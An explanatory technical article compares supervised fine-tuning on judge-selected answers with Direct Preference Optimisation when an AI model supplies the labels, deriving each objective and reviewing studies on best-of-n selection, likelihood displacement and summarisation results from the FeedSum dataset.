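# Supervised fine-tuning on selected outputs versus preference optimisation, when an AI model supplies the labels

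## How a model's judgments become training data

Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation are two ways of continuing to train a large language model after its initial, general training on text. Both require judgments about which answers are good. For years people made these judgments, but developers now often have another AI model score or rank candidate answers, and the same judgments can be used for either method. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model in training learns to reproduce the answers judged best. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs, each containing a better and a worse answer to the same request. The most common preference optimisation algorithm is Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO). Researchers who have compared SFT with DPO disagree about which produces the better model, partly because they have used the same name for different comparisons.

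### What the two methods do with an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the prompt and whatever it has written so far. Multiplying these probabilities along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x) \times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

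Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is an answer with tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$. If a three-token answer has step probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the model produces it 2% of the time. A real summary has about a hundred tokens and its probability is tiny, so it is more useful to compare the probabilities of different answers. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats all training after the general stage as changing which answers a model is likely to give.

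In *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2024) had 13 language models summarise a collection of 14,000 documents and used an AI model to judge the summaries. One document is a transcript from the American public radio network NPR about a visit to Washington by Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari. GPT-4-turbo, a large OpenAI model, summarised it in three sentences covering extremism in Pakistan, doubts about American aid and the debate over how hard to press the country. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a far smaller model, wrote four sentences, the first of which mentions an attack on the US embassy in Islamabad that is not in the transcript.

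SFT on the better summary uses the GPT-4-turbo text as the target and does not use the Mistral summary. At each position, the model receives the transcript and the target's words up to that point, and training raises the probability of the target's next word.

DPO uses both texts as a preference pair, with the GPT-4-turbo summary labelled chosen and the Mistral summary labelled rejected. Training makes the chosen summary more probable relative to the rejected one. DPO measures that change against a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model from before DPO training. A setting called beta controls how far the trained model may move from this copy, and smaller values allow more movement.

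Neither method passes the judge's reasons on to the trained model. The judge commented sentence by sentence on what was wrong with the Mistral summary, including the invented embassy attack. Those comments informed the scores but were left out of the training data. SFT trains on a single text, and DPO trains on a ranking of two whole texts that differ in length, wording and emphasis as well as accuracy.

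Llama3-8B-Instruct, the small Meta model that Song and colleagues were training, had written neither summary. Answers from other models are called off-policy data, as opposed to the on-policy answers that the model in training generates itself. According to Zhao and colleagues, off-policy answers can show a model things it would rarely write unaided, but they do not directly correct the mistakes it makes when continuing its own sentences.

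### Teacher, judge and evaluator

In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues name three roles that GPT-4 and similar models play in these experiments. A teacher writes answers for another model to imitate. A critic, or judge, compares several answers, and its preferences become training labels. An evaluator grades the finished model on prompts held back from training. If a developer fine-tunes on the NPR summary above, GPT-4-turbo is the teacher and Llama3-70B-Instruct, a larger relative of the model being trained, is the judge.

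One model can serve in two of these roles. Sharma and colleagues used the same model as judge and evaluator so that the preferences in training would match those in the test. They thought this setup should favour DPO, since the trained model is evaluated by the same model that judged its training data. Song and colleagues also used their judge as the main evaluator, but added checks by GPT-4o and by people.

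The judge's output can take several forms, the simplest of which is a pairwise verdict. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) showed a judge a text with two candidate summaries and recorded the probabilities it gave to the tokens "1" and "2". Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 show a mild preference, which would be lost if only the answer "1" were recorded. Judges tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so Lee and colleagues ran every pair twice with the order swapped and averaged the results.

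A judge can also score each answer separately. Song and colleagues tried a single overall score from 1 to 5, then three such scores for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness, then percentages. To get the percentages, the judge checks every sentence of the summary against the document, and checks the summary against a list of key facts taken from a human-written reference. Faithfulness is the share of sentences free of factual error. Completeness is the share of key facts that the summary covers, and conciseness is the share of its sentences that carry a key fact. The two NPR summaries came out like this:

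| Summary by | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% (3 of 3) | 60% (3 of 5) | 100% (3 of 3) | 87% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 25% (1 of 4) | 60% (3 of 5) | 50% (2 of 4) | 45% |

Song and colleagues turned scores into pairs by requiring the chosen summary to average at least 80% and the rejected one to score at least 20 points lower. These two summaries comfortably meet both conditions. Some of the marks are debatable. The judge failed Mistral's last sentence because no expert in the transcript warns that Pakistan's instability could endanger American interests, though one does say that extremists infiltrating the security services of a nuclear state keep Washington up at night. A more lenient judge might have passed the sentence. Mistral's average would then be 53%, and the pair would stay the same.

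The form of the label also affects which pairs can be formed. On the 1-to-5 scale, the chosen summary had to score at least 4 and beat the other by at least one point, so two summaries that both score 4 yield no pair, even where percentages would separate them. The percentages also correlated more strongly with human scores than the same judge's single overall score did (rank correlation of 0.65 versus 0.47).

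### Where the practice came from

Summarisation was an early test case for training on comparisons. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 64,832 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Their complaint about plain imitation was that it treats an invented fact no differently from an odd choice of synonym, and that it pushes a model to copy the poor human-written examples along with the good ones. (Letting a judge select the targets goes some way towards answering the second complaint. It does nothing about the first.)

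Their own procedure had three steps. They fine-tuned a model on human-written summaries, then trained a separate reward model to predict which of two summaries a person would prefer. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning. The summariser wrote new summaries, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring summaries more likely, with a penalty for differing too much from the fine-tuned model.

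In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used a model instead of people to label which answers were less harmful. They gave the model about ten written principles and had it choose between two answers in a multiple-choice question. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness. Lee and colleagues then used AI labels for the Reddit summaries. Human evaluators liked the resulting summaries as much as those from a model trained on human labels, and the researchers estimated that the AI labels cost less than a tenth as much.

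Both teams still needed a reward model and a round of reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of computation and is often unstable. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) removed the need for both. They proved that, under a standard model of how people choose between options, training directly on the pairs has the same goal as the longer procedure. This made learning from a judge's preferences about as simple to set up as imitation, so anyone with a set of judged answers could realistically choose either method.

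### Three comparisons under one name

"SFT versus DPO" can refer to at least three different experiments.

| Comparison | SFT learns from | DPO learns from | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher comparison | A strong model's own answers | The same strong model's verdicts on pairs | The prompts and the strong model |
| Same-pairs comparison | The chosen answers only | The chosen and the rejected answers | The prompts, the pairs and the starting model |
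| Best-of-n comparison | The top-scored of n candidates | Pairs drawn from those candidates | The prompts, the candidates, the judge and the starting model |

The teacher comparison tests two ways of using a strong model. Sharma and colleagues took one set of prompts and had GPT-4 (Anthropic's Claude in other runs) either write an answer to each or choose the better of two answers. The comparison is useful to a developer with a budget, but it changes both the training method and the quality of the text that the model learns from. If SFT gives better results, the reason may simply be that GPT-4 writes better answers than the ones it was judging. The DPO side also learned from teacher-written text, because each pair set an answer from the teacher against one from the model in training. Pairs built this way gave better results than pairs sampled entirely from the model. In the basic version,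 the teacher that wrote these answers was the weaker GPT-3.5.

Comparing chosen-only SFT with DPO on the same pairs removes the difference in text quality. SFT imitates the chosen answers and discards the rejected ones, while DPO uses both, so any gap between the results must come from the rejected answers and the way DPO uses them. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Olmo 3* while building an open model at the Allen Institute for AI. They didn't use a judge to label the pairs. For every prompt, they took the chosen answer from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model of the same family, assuming that the larger model's answer would be better. They explained that judging works best with answers from a varied set of models, and that few openly available models wrote out their reasoning in the way they needed. They did add judged pairs for a version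 of Olmo 3 that answers without such reasoning, and there were 125,000 of these pairs according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026).

The best-of-n comparison starts one step earlier, with a pool of judged candidates, and takes each method's training data from it. Song and colleagues trained SFT on the highest-scoring of the 13 summaries of each document and DPO on 92,000 pairs from the same pool. This roughly controls for text quality but not for the amount of text. SFT had at most one target per document, or 14,000 in total, while DPO had between six and seven pairs per document. DPO also trained for 6,000 steps, against 3,000 for SFT, at half the learning rate. If all 13 summaries of a document were weak, SFT could still be trained on a bad one, whereas the 80% threshold kept such summaries out of the chosen side of DPO's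 pairs. DPO could therefore win because of the rejected answers, the greater variety of good ones, or the longer run.

### Why SFT usually comes first

Developers usually use both methods. *WildTrace* (2026) lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three main techniques in current training recipes, with DPO typically following SFT. Olmo 3 went through all three in that order. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes models that first learned to imitate a stronger teacher, Mistral Medium 3, and then went through an online form of DPO, in which the model writes two new answers to each prompt and a reward model ranks them.

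SFT comes before DPO for a practical reason. Zhao and colleagues argue that DPO mostly shifts probability among answers the model could already produce. A model fresh from general training may respond to a request for a summary by continuing the article. Telling it that one good summary beats another is of limited use until it writes summaries, which SFT teaches it to do quickly. Bai and colleagues similarly used a supervised stage to shorten the trial and error that reinforcement learning would otherwise need. *Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training* (2023) provides some direct evidence, as DPO worked better in its experiments when it started from a fine-tuned model than from the raw one.

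When an SFT model already exists, Rafailov and colleagues use it as DPO's reference model, because preference data usually consist of that model's own answers. When none exists, their DPO recipe starts by making one, with SFT on only the chosen answers.

"SFT or DPO" usually means "SFT alone, or SFT and then DPO". Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned on all the prompts in one arm. In the other, they fine-tuned on 10% of the prompts and ran DPO on the remaining 90%, because they had seen that the gains from SFT level off early as prompts are added. Song and colleagues skipped the SFT stage only because Meta had already fine-tuned their starting model, and Ettinger and colleagues started from their own SFT model. In these last two studies, both arms are a second round of training, so the experiments test whether a model that has already learned by imitation gains more from further imitation or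 from comparisons.

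## What each objective learns from the same judgments

Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the training data. SFT and DPO calculate the loss differently, so the same judgments would produce two different models even with unlimited data and flawless training. These ideal models are easy to derive mathematically. Real models fall well short of them, but they show the direction in which each method pushes a model.

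$\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with weights $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model. In a preference pair, $y_w$ is the chosen answer (the winner) and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser). All logarithms are natural.

### Imitating the chosen answers

The loss for SFT on chosen answers is

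$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the training examples. A chosen answer with a probability of 2% adds 3.9 to that average, and one with a probability of 50% adds only 0.7, so training lowers the loss by making chosen answers more likely. The rejected answer appears nowhere in the formula. It loses probability only because all the probabilities must sum to one.

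Now suppose the data are unlimited, and let $q(y \mid x)$ be the share of the chosen answers to $x$ that consist of the text $y$. The loss for one prompt splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y q(y \mid x) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_y q(y \mid x)\log q(y \mid x) + \sum_y q(y \mid x) \log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

The first part doesn't involve the model, so training cannot change it. The second part is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when $\pi_\theta = q$, meaning the model writes each answer exactly as often as that answer appears among the chosen ones.

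How much of an improvement this is depends on where the answers came from. Imitating off-policy answers, such as the summaries that Song and colleagues collected, could take the model a long way from where it started. On-policy pairs are more limiting. In *Preference learning made easy* (2025), Zhang and Ranganath work out the case where both answers in every pair are independent draws from the starting model. If that model writes $y$ with probability $p(y \mid x)$, then

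$$q(y \mid x) = 2\,p(y \mid x)\,w(y \mid x)$$

where $w(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the judge prefers $y$ to another random draw. Since $w$ is at most 1, this kind of SFT can at best double the probability of an answer. Zhang and Ranganath also prove that the ideal SFT model's win rate over the starting model is 0.5 plus twice the variance of $w$. A model whose answers are all about equally good has almost no variance, and picking winners among them achieves almost nothing.

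### Choosing from a larger pool

Best-of-n makes the selection stricter. Here all n candidates are draws from the starting model. If the score is continuous, so that ties never happen, a short argument gives the win rate over the starting model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, imagine n + 1 draws from that model, of which n go to the best-of-n side and one to its opponent. Each draw is equally likely to be the best of them all, so the best-of-n side has the winner with probability

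$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

The distance from the starting model takes one more step. Let $u$ be an answer's percentile, from 0 to 1, among all the answers that the starting model might write. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile $u$ by $n u^{n-1}$, because the other n − 1 draws must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the answers that best-of-n keeps. For those answers, $\log u$ averages $-1/n$, which gives

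$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With two candidates, the win rate is 67% and the divergence is 0.19. With eight, they are 89% and 1.20, and going to 16 adds only another five points to the win rate. The factor $n u^{n-1}$ never exceeds n, so best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely as it was before selection. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses the same limit in a more general setting.

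Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, calculated the highest win rate that any model could reach at each level of KL divergence from the original model. Best-of-n sampling came within one percentage point of that maximum at every level.

The KL formula is exact only for continuous scores. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound for real models, which choose among a finite number of answers. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers. As n increases, the formula keeps growing, but the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$ (about 0.69) and the win rate never exceeds 75%. The formula is close to the truth for a hundred-token summary, where any particular text is very unlikely, but inaccurate for a prompt like "What is the capital of France?", where most of the draws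 will be the same. It also does not describe Song and colleagues' pool, which mixes outputs from different models.

By the earlier argument about SFT, an ideal SFT model trained on unlimited best-of-8 answers reproduces the best-of-8 distribution. Its answers beat the original model's 89% of the time, and it generates only one answer per prompt.

### From rewards to the DPO loss

DPO starts from an assumption about how the judge makes its choices. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, gives every answer a reward $r(x, y)$, a single number for its quality. The chance that the judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

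$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

This assumption is stronger than it looks. Zhang and Ranganath point out that under it, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C about 78% of the time. No set of rewards could fit a judge that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

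The reinforcement learning procedure from the previous section looks for a model with high average reward that stays close to the reference model. As a formula, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where the average is over the model's own answers and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference model. The best possible model has a simple form:

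$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. Dividing by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all possible answers, makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this equation for $r$ and substituting the result into the goal above gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is at its highest, zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

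Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because it is a sum over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round this. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is the probability of the judge's verdict in terms of two language models. Putting the model in training in place of $\pi^*$ and making the actual verdicts as probable as possible gives the DPO loss:

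$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The quantity $s(y)$ is the answer's implicit reward. It is positive if the answer is more likely under the model being trained than under the reference model, and negative if it is less likely. The two models are identical when training begins, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$.

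A training step then pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, both with the same weight. The weight is large when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly, and it shrinks towards zero as the chosen answer's reward rises further above the rejected answer's. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without the weight and found that the model's output could degenerate.

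### Three summaries under both methods

Suppose a model can write only three summaries of a document. It writes A with probability 0.2, B with 0.5 and C with 0.3, and their rewards are 2, 1 and 0. Each training pair consists of two independent draws, which the judge labels according to the Bradley-Terry model. When both draws are the same summary, the pair still gives SFT a target but has no effect on DPO, because the two implicit rewards cancel.

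For SFT, the calculation needs the win probability $w$ of each summary. A random opponent of A is another A 20% of the time, B 50% of the time and C 30% of the time, so

$$w(A) = 0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.881 = 0.730$$

The same sum gives 0.523 for B and 0.308 for C. Doubling each sum and multiplying it by the starting probability gives the ideal SFT model's probabilities. For DPO at a beta of 1, the starting probabilities are multiplied by $e^2$, $e^1$ and $e^0$, and the products are divided by their sum, 3.137. The table also has a row for SFT on the best of eight summaries, with the rewards themselves as the scores.

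| Model | A | B | C | Win rate over the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 50% |
| Chosen-only SFT on pairs | 0.292 | 0.523 | 0.185 | 54% |
| DPO, beta 1 | 0.471 | 0.433 | 0.096 | 60% |
| SFT on best of 8 | 0.832 | 0.168 | 0.000 | 70% |
| DPO, beta 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 73% |

The win rates use the same Bradley-Terry judge and cannot exceed 73%, because even a model that always writes A is sometimes compared with another A, and the judge sometimes prefers B or C to A.

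Chosen-only SFT makes B more likely, although A is clearly better, because B wins slightly more than half of its comparisons. B is also the summary that the model writes most often, so it makes up 52% of the chosen answers, and the SFT model copies that share. DPO at a beta of 1 makes B less likely. The ideal DPO model depends on the rewards, which DPO infers from how often one summary beats another, and not on how often B appears among the chosen answers.

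SFT imitates the selected answers, whereas DPO extrapolates beyond them in the direction of the preference. The AI labeller chose summary A in 73% of the pairs that compared it with summary B. DPO converts that percentage into a reward difference of 1, divides it by beta, and adds the result to the difference between the two starting log-probabilities. At a beta of 0.1, this multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The trained model therefore almost always writes A rather than B, even though the labeller chose B in 27% of the pairs. If most of the labels were flipped, DPO would move the model just as far in the wrong direction.

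With a large enough pool and accurate scores, SFT overtakes DPO at a beta of 1, as in the best-of-8 row, so the results don't support a simple ranking of the two methods. The number of candidates limits SFT, while beta limits DPO.

Real DPO training stops long before it reaches its ideal solution. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, describe a beta of 0.01 as a standard choice. At that setting, the ideal solution would multiply the odds by $e^{100}$, a number with 44 digits, for a reward difference of 1. Zhang and Ranganath compared ideal and actual win rates using Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, with another model as both judge and evaluator. SFT and DPO with larger betas did about as well as the theory predicts, but DPO with smaller betas fell well short. They conclude that DPO has the better target but SFT is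 easier to optimise.

The ideal figures also assume that training can change each summary's probability independently. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example where it can't, again with three answers whose rewards are 2, 1 and 0. Its toy model has a single adjustable number, which can make the middle answer more likely only by making the best one less likely. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO made the best answer the most likely, at 0.48. With 50 comparisons between the middle and worst answers and five of each other pair, DPO made the best answer the least likely, at 0.21. A language model has billions of weights, so it is far less constrained, but its answers still share those weights.

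### Where the probability goes

DPO gains extrapolation but loses control over how likely each answer is on its own. Its loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities, so it stays the same if both answers become a thousand times less likely.

If the data for the three summaries contained only pairs of A and B, the ideal DPO model at a beta of 1 would have to write A about 1.09 times as often as B. Probabilities of 0.471, 0.433 and 0.096 for A, B and C satisfy this, but so do 0.050, 0.046 and 0.904, where the model nearly always writes C, the worst summary. The two models have the same DPO loss. In the original example, the pairs containing C ruled out the second model. A real prompt has an enormous number of possible answers, and the data often contain just two of them.

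Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, give an even starker example. A model has three possible answers with starting probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the only training pair prefers the first to the second. Changing the probabilities to 0.2, 0 and 0.8 brings the DPO loss all the way down to zero. The chosen answer has become less likely, and all the lost probability has gone to an answer that no judge ever looked at. The SFT loss reaches zero only if the model always gives the first answer. (That model has a DPO loss of zero as well. The trouble is that DPO has no reason to prefer it.)

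Minimising the DPO loss does not guarantee that the KL penalty will prevent this. The penalty in the derivation covers every possible answer, but Pipano and colleagues proved that a penalty covering only the answers in the data leads to exactly the same loss. They also showed what the best model under the narrower penalty does if some answer outside the data has a reward at least as high as those inside it. Every answer in the data, including the chosen ones, then ends up with at most 37% of its starting probability.

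Measurements confirm that chosen answers often do become less likely. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked 100 preference pairs while DPO trained GPT-2 Medium, a small and old OpenAI model:

| Passes through the data | Average log-probability, chosen | Average log-probability, rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
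| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

This is steady progress by the measure DPO optimises, but a typical chosen answer ended up more than 26 orders of magnitude less likely than after the first pass. A thousand passes is far more than anyone would use in practice, but the decline also occurs in ordinary training. Yin and colleagues trained small coding models on 2,500 examples and checked their probabilities every 100 updates. SFT made the chosen programs steadily more likely. DPO made both the chosen and the rejected programs less likely, even when it followed SFT, and probability concentrated on the outputs the model was already most likely to produce. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports the same concentration in a small Pythia model trained on dialogue.

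Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of Reddit summaries. Of the chosen summaries that lost probability in the first pass through the data, 99.6% kept losing it in each of the next three. The trained model's win rate against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 52% after one pass to 45% after two and 35% after four. The researchers then replaced the KL penalty with one designed to resist such losses. The chosen summaries lost much less probability, and the win rate stayed at about 51% throughout. This suggests that the lost probability and the falling win rate are connected, but the new penalty also changes other things about training, and one dataset is limited evidence.

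Razin, Malladi and colleagues named the problem likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They point out that DPO has improved many models in general use, so the benign kind may well be common. Yin and colleagues argue that displacement can even be useful. The chosen program may be faster than the rejected one without being the fastest possible, and the probability it loses might go to a faster program.

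Razin and colleagues studied where the probability goes by training models on a single prompt, a statement to agree or disagree with in one word. Training OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" also cut the probability of the chosen word, from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the probability went to other spellings such as "yes".

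They explain this by how a model picks its next token. The model condenses the text so far into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and compares it with a stored vector for every token. The closer the match, the more probable the token. DPO moves the text's vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. "No" and "Never" have a lot in common, including their negative meaning, and the subtraction removes most of it. The remaining direction may have little to do with "No" and can happen to point towards "Yes".

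For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score that measures how similar the model's internal vectors are for the chosen and rejected texts. They tested it on subsets of UltraFeedback, a public collection of preference pairs with AI labels. The chosen answers lost more probability when the pairs were more similar, and gained probability in the least similar pairs. The number of edits needed to turn one text into the other did not predict the losses.

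The paper's last experiment is the closest to how developers use AI judges. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two answers to each unsafe request, and a judge model marked which answers were refusals. Refusals counted as better. Because the model was already fairly cautious, more than 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals, and a separate reward model chose between them. DPO on these pairs was meant to make the model refuse more often, but its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The labels were reasonable, but in most pairs DPO had almost nothing to distinguish except the wording of two refusals, and some of the probability those refusals lost went to harmful answers.

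### Adding an imitation term

SFT holds up the probability of the chosen answer, which is exactly what DPO fails to do. The obvious remedy is to train on both losses at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}$ is DPO or a similar loss, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the imitation term. Making both answers less likely can still reduce the first term, but it now raises the second.

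An early version was BoNBoN, which Gui and colleagues designed to teach a model the best-of-n distribution. They drew eight answers per prompt and used the best one as the SFT target. For the pairwise part, they set the best answer against the worst and used IPO, a relative of DPO that trains towards a fixed gap. Most methods leave the developer to choose that gap. Gui and colleagues calculated the one that a true best-of-n model would show on average:

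$$(n-1)\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{n-1}\right)$$

For eight candidates, the difference in log-probability between the best and worst has to grow by about 18. With this setting, the same model is ideal for both parts of the loss.

Gui and colleagues compared the methods on Pythia-2.8b with Reddit summaries and dialogue, using an existing reward model to rank the answers. SFT on the best answers alone brought only a marginal improvement, far short of the 89% win rate it should have reached in theory. They attribute the shortfall to SFT needing much more data. The pairwise losses alone reached high win rates but changed the model in other ways, in some cases nearly doubling the length of its answers. BoNBoN reached comparable win rates with much less change in length. The same reward model ranked the training answers and decided the win rates, so the win rates show how well each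 method produces answers that this model prefers, though the difference in length doesn't depend on its judgments.

Later hybrids mostly keep DPO as the pairwise part. Yin and colleagues change the balance as training proceeds:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the average probability (a geometric mean) that the model gives to each token of the chosen answer. While the chosen answer is still unlikely, training is mostly imitation. DPO takes over as it becomes more familiar. In their measurements, this made chosen programs more likely and rejected ones less likely. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) uses a fixed weight in training Qwen3.5-4B, a recent small model, and calls the SFT part a retention term because it anchors the probability of the chosen answer.

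Researchers have not agreed on how strong the imitation should be. Gui and colleagues set the weights so that both losses contributed about equally. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) added SFT to ordinary DPO and tried five weights from 0.01 to 0.5. At 0.5 the two losses were about the same size at the start of training, but the best result on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of general helpfulness, came at 0.03. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that a weight of 1 behaved well in its analysis and a weight of 10 did not, and warned that too much imitation leads to overfitting. These weights are hard to compare because the size of each loss depends on beta and on whether the researchers adjust for answer length.

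One possible mathematical reason for the disagreement is that the two halves of BoNBoN have the same ideal model, while ordinary DPO and SFT have different ones. A strong SFT term therefore does no harm in the long run in BoNBoN, but it changes the result when added to ordinary DPO. In the example with three summaries, DPO at a beta of 1 raises A to 0.47, and adding more SFT moves A back towards 0.29.

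Another remedy is to filter the training pairs instead of changing the loss. In Razin and colleagues' experiment with unsafe requests, adding an SFT term stopped the refusal rate from falling. Keeping the original loss and training on only the 5% of pairs whose two answers were least similar raised the refusal rate by more.

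## Results on summarisation

Song and colleagues made the fullest comparison of SFT and DPO on one set of AI judgments, using a collection of judged summaries they named FeedSum. DPO performed much better, which they attribute to SFT learning from only one summary per document while DPO learns from many. Their figures are stronger evidence for DPO's advantage than for this explanation of it.

### FeedSum and its four judges

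The 14,000 documents come from seven existing datasets, with 2,000 from each. They are news articles, how-to guides, government reports, medical papers, everyday conversations, interviews and meetings. The how-to guides average 73 words and the government reports about 3,600. Thirteen models summarised the documents. Ten were large language models, including GPT-4-turbo, and the other three (BART, Pegasus and Flan-T5) were older, smaller models fine-tuned on news summaries.

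This gave 182,000 summaries, of which Song and colleagues kept about 125,000. They dropped documents that were too long for the judge to read and cases where the judge's reply was incomplete or nonsensical. This filtering removed long documents most often, leaving only 31% of the summaries of government reports, compared with 85% for the how-to guides. The results are therefore weaker evidence about long documents than a reader might assume from the list of sources.

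The judge scored the summaries in four ways, labelled C1 to C4. For each, Song and colleagues formed 92,000 pairs and trained Llama3-8B-Instruct on them with DPO. The table gives the rank correlation between the judge's scores and human scores for individual summaries, followed by the trained model's average for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. Llama3-70B-Instruct graded summaries of 1,400 new documents, and people graded summaries of 70.

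| Set-up | Judge | Scores | Correlation with people | Average, AI grader | Average, human graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | – | – | 0.632 | 0.774 |
| C1 | Llama3-8B-Instruct | One, from 1 to 5 | 0.358 | 0.628 | 0.787 |
| C2 | Llama3-70B-Instruct | One, from 1 to 5 | 0.470 | 0.662 | 0.820 |
| C3 | Llama3-70B-Instruct | Three, from 1 to 5 | 0.589 | 0.662 | 0.819 |
| C4 | Llama3-70B-Instruct | Three percentages | 0.649 | 0.735 | 0.879 |

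In C1, the judge was the same small model that DPO then trained. It gave most summaries a 3 or a 4 whatever their source, so poor summaries often ended up on the chosen side of a pair. Training on these pairs lowered faithfulness from 0.864 to 0.836. The human graders also found a drop in faithfulness, from 0.902 to 0.868, but they gave the model higher marks for completeness and conciseness. Training on a weak judge's labels can apparently improve summaries in some ways while making them less accurate.

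C3 did no better than C2, which is odd because C3's scores agreed more closely with human ones. The reason is probably the pairs that the scores produced. On a scale of 1 to 5, the large judge rarely gave a language model's summary less than 4, so most of the rejected summaries came from the three older models (74% in C2 and 81% in C3). DPO could do well on such pairs just by telling newer models' writing from older models', which was of little use to Llama3-8B-Instruct. With C4's percentages, the older models wrote only 31% of the rejected summaries and 19% of the chosen ones. As a result, many more pairs compared two summaries from newer models.

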